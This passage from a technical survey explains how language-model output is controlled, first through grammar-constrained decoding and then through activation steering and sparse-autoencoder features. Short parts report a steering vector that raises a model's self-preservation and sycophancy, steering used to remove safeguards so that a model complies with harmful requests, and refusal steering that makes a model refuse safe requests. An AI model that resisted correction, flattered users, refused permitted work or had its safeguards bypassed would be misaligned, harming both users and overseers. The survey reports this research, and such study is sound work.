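| ) | 0.30 | closes the parenthesis | 0.50 |
| + | 0.20 | continues the sum | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.10 | turns 1 into 12 | 0.17 |
| end of text | 0.25 | leaves the parenthesis open | 0 |
| ( | 0.05 | skips the plus sign | 0 |
| equals | 0.10 | does not exist in the grammar | 0 |

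Here α is 0.60. The system draws one of the three remaining tokens, updates the parser and repeats. The end marker becomes available only when the text is complete.

Enforcing a grammar is difficult because its basic symbols, such as a number or the word "true", often don't match the model's tokens. A token may hold a whole symbol ("true"), part of one ("tru") or several at once ("}]"). A second program, the lexer, therefore groups characters into symbols before the parser reads them. After "1", the lexer can't yet determine whether the number is finished, because the next token could be "2" or "+".

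Running the lexer and parser from scratch on tens of thousands of tokens would take seconds at every step. GreatGramma, an algorithm from 2025, avoids this by preparing in advance a table of the symbols that each token could produce from each state of the lexer. After a number, for example, "+" is always acceptable, and a space followed by another number never is. A closing parenthesis is acceptable only if an earlier parenthesis is still open, so the system has to check that while it generates text.

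### What providers promise

OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024. A developer supplies a JSON schema, which lists the fields the output must contain and the type of value in each. In OpenAI's own evaluation, reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, its new GPT-4o model followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with under 40% for a GPT-4 model from 2023. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better, so the difference doesn't come from masking alone.

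OpenAI promises in its *Structured Outputs* guide that the model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". An older setting, JSON mode, ensures valid JSON but not the right fields. Anthropic likewise promises in *Structured outputs* to "guarantee schema-compliant responses through constrained decoding".

Both promises have limits. The model can still refuse a request on safety grounds, although OpenAI's interface lets a program detect this. The schemas also can't express every rule. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, those for Claude can't restrict the size of a number or the length of a string. A developer can require a person's age to be a number, but needs a separate check to reject an age of 900.

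### What the guarantee covers

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a simple proof of the basic guarantee that every output that ends is valid. This holds because the decoder allows only tokens that keep a valid ending possible, and allows the end marker only when the text is complete.

But a valid output can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues give the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 and require the answer in a JSON field. Their constrained model returned {"answer": "27"}, which fits the required format, but x is 14. 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step.

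The output may also never end. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI structured outputs*, warned in 2024 that a confused model can keep printing valid text without closing the JSON object. The system then cuts it off at the token limit, leaving incomplete JSON. The mask can't prevent this, because a quoted string can always go on for one more character. A grammar avoids this problem if every text it permits fits within the token limit.

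Some systems enforce rules that an ordinary grammar can't, such as requiring a program to use only variables it has defined. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, enforced this rule by updating the permitted names and types as the program grows. They used a simplified version of the programming language Lua to generate new rules for a video game while it was running. With further restrictions on the language, they could also guarantee that each script would finish without errors. Such a script may still not do what the player or designer asked for. A grammar can't define a friendly tone, so any guarantee about tone has to be statistical.

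### A machine-checked proof

The shortcuts that make masking fast are easy to get wrong. When GreatGramma's developers tested earlier tools, they found some that blocked valid tokens and some that never finished preparing a simple grammar. Bhat and colleagues therefore proved GreatGramma's method correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For any text that can still be completed, they proved that

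$$\text{the checker permits } v \text{ after } w \iff \text{some } u \text{ makes } wvu \text{ a valid text}$$

Here w is the sequence of tokens so far, v is a candidate token and u is a possible continuation. The checker also permits the end marker exactly when w is already valid. It therefore never blocks a usable token or permits one that makes a valid output impossible.

The proof makes several assumptions. Every character must also be a token, and no token or grammar symbol may be empty. The lexer and the parser must each be able to reach a valid ending from any of their states. The most restrictive assumption is that some whitespace character always ends the symbol before it and doesn't affect parsing. A newline does this in JSON, but a space doesn't, because it can appear inside a quoted string.

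GreatGramma needs this separator to keep its table finite. A separator can always go between two symbols to stop them from merging, so the checker only has to look one symbol beyond the candidate token. Python and YAML, a format for settings files, may not meet this condition, since whitespace can carry meaning in both.

Writing the proof exposed an error in the published algorithm. If a symbol consists of any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a", the text "ab" is unfinished. The original lexer let the output end there because it had returned to its starting state and treated the text as empty. Bhat and colleagues gave the lexer a separate starting state and proved the corrected version.

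They showed that a simplified form of JSON meets all the assumptions. Every other grammar needs its own proof, and the theorem doesn't cover the software that commercial providers run. The proof treats the language model only as a source of probabilities and assumes nothing about the inside of the neural network, so the guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the model produces those probabilities.

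### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking also changes how often each valid text appears. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Parser Already Knows* with a format that permits 17 five-digit strings: 00000 and the 16 strings of zeros and ones that begin with 1. Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. If the system generated strings without a mask and discarded the invalid ones, each valid string would appear about 6% (1/17) of the time.

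With masking, 00000 appears half the time. The mask permits both digits at the start, so half of the generated strings begin with 0, and after that first 0 it permits only zeros. Each of the other 16 strings appears 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. After an initial 1, every continuation is valid. After an initial 0, the unmasked model would write a valid string only once in 16 attempts. Reddy and colleagues give the general formula for the probability of a finished text under masking:

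$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha_1\,\alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T}$$

For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16. Dividing the original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, α is always 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking therefore favors texts for which it had to exclude likely alternatives.

### Weighting by the chance of a valid ending

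The exact correction uses Bayes' rule again, with validity as the attribute. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would go on to a valid ending. For the first digit, 0 gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/16 and 1 gets 1/2 × 1. Rescaling these weights gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. A real format, however, has far too many possible endings to compute that chance exactly.

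Özgü and colleagues estimate it with SHIM, a small model that takes as input the state of the lexer and parser and the candidate token. They trained SHIM much as Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier, using 1,000 texts that the language model wrote without a mask, each labelled as valid or invalid. Fitting it takes at most five minutes per grammar. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask already permits, so the output stays valid.

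The researchers tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The average KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.165 with masking alone and 0.038 with a simple version of SHIM. Generation took 2.5 seconds per text with SHIM and 3.0 without it, possibly because SHIM avoided long detours. ASAp, an older method that learns from dead ends by sampling repeatedly, had a divergence of 0.351 and took 16.6 seconds, but the researchers stopped it at 100 samples per grammar because running it fully would have taken too long. On four database queries, SHIM did better than masking in three cases and worse in one. These figures measure how closely the output follows the model's own probabilities, not whether the formulas and queries were correct.

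### Ctrl-G and required keywords

Ctrl-G, introduced in 2024, calculates the chance of success exactly, but for a simpler companion model. This companion is a hidden Markov model trained on text generated by the language model. It moves through a series of hidden states and produces one token from each. Since each state depends only on the one before it, an algorithm can add up the probabilities of all possible endings without listing them.

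Ctrl-G represents the requirement as an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. To require four keywords in any order, the automaton needs at least 16 states, one for each combination of keywords that the text may already contain. At every step, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for a token by the companion model's estimate of how likely a text with that token is to meet the requirement.

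Suppose a text must contain "ice", and both models give that word a probability of 1% at every position. With 20 tokens left, choosing any other word leaves 19 more chances, and the companion's estimate of the probability of success is about 17%, while choosing "ice" makes success certain. Ctrl-G therefore raises the probability of "ice" from 1% to about 5%. It raises it to 50% with two tokens left, and to 100% at the last position, because every other token has a factor of zero there.

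This guarantees the keyword even if the companion model is inaccurate. Prompting is much less reliable, since neither instruction-tuned model in Lorandi and Belz's re-test included all four keywords in more than 29% of its texts. But an inaccurate companion model may place a keyword so late that it no longer fits the sentence. Özgü and colleagues add that imitating the whole language model takes a lot of resources, and that a finite automaton can't represent the unlimited nesting that languages such as SQL permit.

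### Sampling in parallel and going back

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion without a second model. It extends many partial texts in parallel under the mask and multiplies each text's weight by α at every step. In the digit example, half of the partial texts begin with 0, and their weight halves at each of the four remaining steps, to 1/16. The texts that begin with 1 keep a weight of 1. The total weight of 00000 is then 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, compared with 16/32 for all the others, so its share is the correct 1/17. As it generates, the system drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones.

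With only a few partial texts, the result can be far from exact. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) ran the method with ten partial texts on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 57.8 at finding names in news stories, compared with 43.4 for masking with greedy decoding. At turning English into written labels for signs in sign language, it scored 23.6, compared with 33.9 for greedy masking. Their version also adjusted the weights with checks designed for each task, so these scores don't isolate the effect of correcting the mask. The method required about ten times as much generation as a greedy pass.

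*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) lets the system go back and change what it has written. In the paper's example, a programmer needs to calculate the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model gives a 57.4% probability to `matrix_rank`, a function that this version no longer has. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, gets 19.2%, and the unrelated `matrix_power` gets 0.2%. The mask can't block the opening `matrix`, because other valid names begin with it. After the model writes `matrix`, the mask removes `rank` and leaves mostly `power`, so `matrix_power` comes out 57.7% of the time.

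When AdapTrack finds that `matrix_rank` is invalid, it recalculates the probability of the opening, which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps the opening with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different one. Applying this rule throughout the text corrects for all the invalid options found so far.

In a test with 419 TensorFlow functions whose names had changed, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the right new name 11.0% of the time with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. That test was built to provoke the problem, but Qwen2.5 Coder 7B also improved on 1,000 real files from GitHub, from 35.6% to 49.3%. AdapTrack ran the language model about 60% more often than plain masking in the test with renamed functions, and about 20% more often with the old names.

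### Drafting first and training for the grammar

Restoring the model's own distribution helps only as far as that distribution favors good outputs. Reddy and colleagues instead improve the distribution before applying the mask. The model first writes a draft without the mask. The system then adds this draft to the prompt and generates the final output under the mask. If the draft ends with "x = 14", the model already gives a high probability to the required brackets and the number 14, so the mask changes little.

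Drafting raised the average share of correct answers from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four sets of problems. A model with one billion parameters improved from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Drafting requires a second round of generation, although a smaller model can handle the formatting.

GrammarRL moves the extra work into training. For each input, the model generates three outputs by random sampling and one by beam search, all under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The reconstruction score is lower for generic outputs that lose information. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with high combined scores more likely, without requiring anyone to supply correct answers.

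After training, GrammarRL needs only greedy decoding. Across three tasks and three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, it scored an average of 9.8 points higher than constrained greedy decoding without this training. Its average lead over beam search without this training was smaller, at about 3.6 points, and beam search was better at finding names. However, beam search took about three times as much computation as greedy decoding. GrammarRL needs new training for each new grammar.

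### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. Reddy and colleagues cite losses of 10% to 30% from this and similar work. To find the cause, they separated the effect of describing the format in the prompt from the effect of masking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of difficult maths problems. The last column is from their main experiment, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft before the masked output.

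| Model size | Plain prompt | Format described | Described and masked | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while masking lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6. Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking causes most of the drop.

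But a mask can also keep the model from reasoning before it answers. In their equation example, the only field is the final answer, so the model must give it after a few tokens of punctuation. A model that has only been given a description of the format can still work through the problem first. The drafting results support this explanation, since a free draft recovered between a third and three quarters of the loss compared with the plain prompt. Some of the loss remains, especially in the 7B and 14B models, so the lack of prior reasoning may not be the whole cause.

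The comparison between masking and prompting also depends on whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts. On GSM8K, Reddy and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both correct and in the right format. By that measure, masking beat a written request for the format in five of the six models. Masking raised the 1.5B model's score from 13.3% to 49.4% but lowered the 14B model's from 91.1% to 86.4%. On FOLIO, which asks for formulas in formal logic, prompting succeeded at most 1% of the time and masking 15% to 23%.

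Results for code are mixed too. In the AdapTrack paper, Li and colleagues used plain masking to enforce consistent types in TypeScript programs, testing four models of about seven billion parameters each on two benchmarks. With greedy decoding, masking raised the share of programs that passed their tests in three of the eight comparisons and lowered it in five. When the models had three random attempts at each problem, masking helped in all eight.

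A correct mask can't have caused the losses with greedy decoding. If the unmasked program passes its tests, it is valid, and each of its tokens was the model's top choice, so a correct mask would leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to limitations of the type checker. By the same reasoning, a correct mask can harm a greedy answer only when the model would otherwise have broken the format, for instance by writing out intermediate steps.

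The models in these tests have at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's strongest models is unclear. Developers can reduce the risk by applying the mask only to the final answer, or by putting a reasoning field before the answer field.

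## From 2023: changing the model's internal activations

Masking can enforce a format but not a friendly tone. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to control tone and similar properties by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it generates text. PPLM had to compute new gradients for every token. Once someone has found a steering vector, using it takes little more than one addition per token.

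### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. An early sign of this was that taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

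A vector of 16,384 numbers has room for only 16,384 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to handle far more concepts than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) therefore also assumes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks use directions that are almost at right angles. Vastly more of these fit in the same space, but they overlap slightly, so pushing the activations along one direction also moves them a little along others.

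Some of the evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from simple classifiers that detect a concept, such as sentiment, from a weighted sum of the activations. Their success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) argues that steering is stronger evidence, because moving the activations along a direction changes the text. Researchers have found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, though not everyone accepts that all concepts are represented this way.

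### A steering vector in two dimensions

To find a steering vector, a developer collects texts that have a property (the set P) and texts that lack it (the set N), runs the model on all of them and records the activations h at one layer. The vector v is the difference between the two averages, and the system adds it with a chosen strength α:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

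Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the first tracking positive sentiment and the second formality. Two positive reviews give (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1). Two negative reviews give (−1, 2) and (1, 2), which average to (0, 2). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives the steering vector, (2, −1).

The model now has to choose between "wonderful" and "awful", and its activations are (−1, 2). If the gap between the two words' scores equals the first number, softmax gives these results:

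| Strength α | Activations | Chance of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−3, 3) | 5% |
| 0 | (−1, 2) | 27% |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 73% |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 95% |

Raising α also has the unintended effect of making the text less formal. The vector's second component is −1 only because the positive reviews happened to be less formal than the negative ones. In a real network, the later layers do much more than read a single number, so a large α can also garble the text by pushing the activations to values that never occurred in training.

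### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), needs only one pair of prompts. In one example, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer, and multiplied the difference by a chosen strength. They then added the result to the model's activations near the start of the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued the prompt with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For demonstrations like this, the researchers generated three pairs of texts and showed the one they found most striking.

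When GPT-2 XL was steered at the best layer with a vector made from "weddings" and a blank space, more than 90% of its continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. In another test, GPT-3.5 judged whether the continuations were about a given topic. Steering raised the share judged to be on topic by 5 to 20% for every topic except art.

Turner and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised its success rate from 41.7% to 66.9% for negative reviews, and from 13.8% to 26.8% for positive ones. It lowered the average toxicity score only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108. The toxicity score of OPT, an older model, fell more, from 0.134 to 0.112, but its perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

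Turner and colleagues report that ActAdd was much more fluent than prompting and PREADD, but the comparison is unfair. They took many of the figures for competing methods from the PREADD paper, whose experiments sampled from the full range of tokens. Their own runs used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.3, which removes most improbable tokens and so tends to lower perplexity for any method.

The wedding vector barely changed the model's answers on a test of factual knowledge. The researchers did not test reasoning. They also pointed out that some vectors fail and that a user has to choose both a layer and a strength. This makes steering harder to use than a prompt, but steering can be strengthened gradually and a prompt can't.

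### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts can differ in accidental ways, as the reviews in the two-dimensional example did. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The two texts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter, "A" or "B". One answer showed the behavior and the other showed its opposite. The researchers took the difference between the two texts' activations at that letter, averaged it across all pairs, and added the resulting vector to the activations at every token after the user's prompt.

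The table shows results for Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 new questions per behavior. Each figure is the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the answer showing the behavior. For the last two columns, the system prompt included an instruction to show the behavior.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
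| Accepting changes to itself | 45 | 57 | 83 | 79 | 93 |
| Inventing facts | 42 | 54 | 78 | 52 | 87 |
| Preferring a small reward now | 44 | 49 | 66 | 81 | 94 |
| Self-preservation | 28 | 35 | 63 | 52 | 78 |
| Refusing requests | 56 | 78 | 86 | 95 | 92 |
| Sycophancy | 56 | 63 | 60 | 67 | 63 |

For the first four behaviors, the vector and the prompt together did better than either alone. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did not increase when the researchers added its vector, though the vector had some effect on free text from the smaller 7B model. That model's sycophancy rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the steered model called it "a great idea". Larger multipliers made the text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers.

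Panickssery and colleagues' figures suggest a larger loss of general ability than the minimal one they describe. They tested the 13B model on MMLU questions with two options each, where guessing gives 50%. The unsteered model assigned the right answer an average probability of 63%. Subtracting the vector for inventing facts, as a developer would want to do, lowered this to 57%, removing nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 58%.

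Steering remains attractive because it takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector in under five minutes on one GPU. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering also usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged, although its main subject is how unreliable the vectors can be.

### Sparse autoencoders

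A developer who uses contrasting examples has to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for many directions at once, without labels. It is a small network that takes a vector of activations x and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, and b, w_i and c_i are learned numbers. Training minimizes

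$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that most features are at zero for any given token. People or language models then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained.

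One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. According to the 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. It responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so a label based on the strongest examples gives false confidence.

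### Clamping a feature

To steer with a feature, the system can clamp it, which means holding its activity at a chosen value α whatever the text. The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so the system first computes the part it misses, e = x − x̂. It then sets f_i to α, rebuilds the activations and adds e back. Since the reconstruction is a simple sum, everything except feature i cancels out:

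$$x' = x + \bigl(\alpha - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

If a feature has an activity of 2, clamping it to 10 is the same as adding 8 times its direction. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping it to 10 adds 10 times the direction. Clamping is therefore steering with a vector whose strength depends on how active the feature already is.

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives examples of its responses. When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge in the fog. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it typically described the bridge.

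Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, in contrast to a system prompt or fine-tuning. The change was precise in that it affected a single feature, but the model then mentioned the bridge in answers to most questions, whether or not it was relevant.

### Steering against social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether features had a more useful application. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Strengths between −5 and 5 left the model's general knowledge largely intact for all 29 features. Beyond that range, its accuracy fell sharply, and extreme values could make the model unusable.

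Within the safe range, some features had the intended effect. Turning up the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 reduced the overall bias score on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, by about 3%. Bias about age fell by 17% and bias about disability by 7%, while accuracy held steady. The "Neutrality and Impartiality" feature reduced bias in all nine categories but may have slightly lowered accuracy.

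Other features had effects you wouldn't expect from their labels. Raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, perhaps because the model then overemphasized gender. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. An anti-abortion feature made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature raised that share by only 3.9%.

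This is partly because a label describes the texts that activate a feature, which may differ from the texts the model produces when someone turns the feature up. For example, turning up a feature labeled as discussions of discrimination may change how much the model discriminates, but the label doesn't indicate whether it will discriminate more or less.

The tests had technical weaknesses too. Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, and steered the model both while it processed the question and while it generated the answer. A few preliminary experiments suggested that ordinary prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering, so side effects alone may not be a reason to prefer prompts.

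*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar drawback in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. Steering the model towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more safe ones. Its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell too, though it refused none of those test questions, so the steering must have made its answers worse.

Vectors from contrasting examples have reduced bias more than prompting in at least one comparison. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight of these vectors, for categories such as age, gender and race, and the vectors did better in every case. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, which supplied the training examples, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, StereoSet. The vectors may therefore have partly captured something specific to BBQ's questions.

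### AxBench: steering against prompting

Early studies of steering usually tested only a few concepts, often with multiple-choice questions. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which tested 500 concepts on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball.

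A language model then gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept naturally, following the instruction and writing fluent English. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, as in Xu and colleagues' later comparison of prompting and steering. A zero on any of them makes the final score zero, so a text that keeps mentioning baseball but contains no poem scores zero.

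| Method | How it works | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks for the concept in words | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | trains a small edit to the activations for each concept | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | trains a single direction for each concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | subtracts the average activations of contrasting texts | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | turns up the feature labeled with the concept | 0.165 |

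Sparse autoencoders, which had produced Golden Gate Claude, averaged 0.165, less than a fifth of prompting's score. A method would get roughly that average if one response in six scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The difference in means, the basis of Panickssery and colleagues' method, did only slightly better. Training helped a great deal, even when the result was still just one direction, so the low scores were at least partly due to the usual ways of finding the vector, not just the limits of adding one.

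### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

AxBench used existing feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public website. Language models had written most of these labels from examples. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the autoencoders had failed because of poor labels and badly chosen features. They looked for better features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

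For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting a given tag, and compared its predictions with the tags that users had really chosen. The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A feature that detects 40 of 50 baseball posts and wrongly flags 10 others has an F1 score of 80/100, or 0.8. Jørgensen and Hansen reweighted the false alarms to compare common tags with rare ones. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only features that seemed likely to affect the output, and chose the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

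With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B scored close to the level AxBench had reported for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. This held for several of the forums. Steering nearly matched prompting on the score for including the concept, but prompting still had the higher overall score.

The two studies differ in several ways, and the choice of concepts may matter most. AxBench tested every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested only tags for which they had found a well-matched feature. Their result shows that a good label can predict what a feature does, which is useful to researchers who want to understand the model but not to a user whose concept has no well-matched feature.

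The tags were also simpler than AxBench's labels, and prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new tags. LoRA might also have scored higher with them, so the gap between steering and LoRA could be wider than it looks.

They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature and tag. They describe AxBench as having used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing it for each concept, so this probably explains little. Their use of autoencoders with fewer active features also seems to matter little, because versions with more active features performed about as well. Better selection did matter, since features that their procedure had picked worked better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels.

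Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers trained the model to respond to prompts. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how networks represent concepts, but for someone who just wants a poem about baseball, that training is a good reason to use a prompt.

### Steering with feedback

None of these methods specifies how strongly to steer at each layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) borrows an answer from engineering. A car's cruise control compares the actual speed with the desired speed and adjusts the throttle. If the adjustment depends only on the current difference between the two, the car will go slightly too slowly uphill, because at the desired speed the difference would be zero and the controller would apply no extra power. Engineers call this remaining gap a steady-state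 error.

Nguyen and colleagues show that standard steering works in the same way. Its error is the difference r_k between the average activations of wanted and unwanted text at layer k, and it adds a vector proportional to that error. PID Steering adds two more terms to this vector, here called u_k, and the layers play the role of time:

$$u_k = K_p\, r_k + K_i\,(r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{k-1}) + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

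The proportional term K_p responds to the present error. The integral term K_i adds up errors from earlier layers, so a small error that persists leads to a growing correction. This can push the activations past the target, so the derivative term K_d reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking. Suppose that, along one direction, the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, with K_p = 1 and K_i = K_d = 0.1. The correction at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.6, compared with 2 for proportional steering.

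The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, averaged over ten runs. All figures are percentages. For each model, the first column shows toxicity as measured by an ordinary classifier, and the second shows toxicity as judged by a language model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, classifier | Gemma 2 2B, judge | Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, classifier | Llama 3 8B, judge | Llama 3 8B, MMLU |
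|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 15.00 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 13.43 | 53.0 | 5.57 | 15.73 | 65.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20 | 5.35 | 51.7 | 1.82 | 6.70 | 64.3 |
| Proportional, layer by layer | 0.68 | 3.23 | 51.8 | 1.21 | 5.09 | 64.2 |
| PID Steering | 0.51 | 2.90 | 51.3 | 0.72 | 4.36 | 64.5 |

ActAdd hardly changed toxicity here, while contrastive activation addition cut it by more than half. The fourth method improved on that by computing each layer's vector after steering the earlier layers, to account for their effects. PID Steering gave the lowest toxicity on both models and both measures, but its lead over the fourth method is about as large as the variation between runs that the paper reports.

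Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the integral term removes part of the steady-state error. The proof concerns the average gap between two sets of activations, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular text will be non-toxic. The feedback is also more limited than in a car, because the system measures the errors on training prompts and fixes the vectors in advance. It doesn't check during generation whether the text still meets the goal.

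### Persona vectors and deployed models

Turner and colleagues noted that commercial interfaces generally don't expose a model's activations, so outsiders can usually steer only open-weight models. They can use steering to remove a model's safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues used PID Steering to get Qwen2.5 14B to comply with 92.7% of harmful requests in their test.

A company can steer its own closed model, as Anthropic did for a day with Golden Gate Claude. But Anthropic's study of social bias concluded that a steered model would need careful evaluation before deployment. Jørgensen and Hansen are more pessimistic about using features in production, and describe steering with them as "controlled damage" to the model.

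In 2025, Anthropic's work on persona vectors offered a way to use steering without altering activations in the finished model. Runjin Chen and colleagues started from a written description of a character trait, such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to invent facts. A language model used the description to write questions, along with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The researchers ran an open model on the questions with both kinds of prompt. The difference between its average activations in the two sets of answers gave a vector for the trait.

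Subtracting this vector during generation weakened the trait but could also reduce general ability, as in Panickssery and colleagues' tests. The researchers therefore tried adding it during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the model the unwanted trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the data. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model runs without steering. In their experiments, this limited the growth of the trait and preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector afterwards.

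## From 2024: why the effects of internal changes are hard to predict

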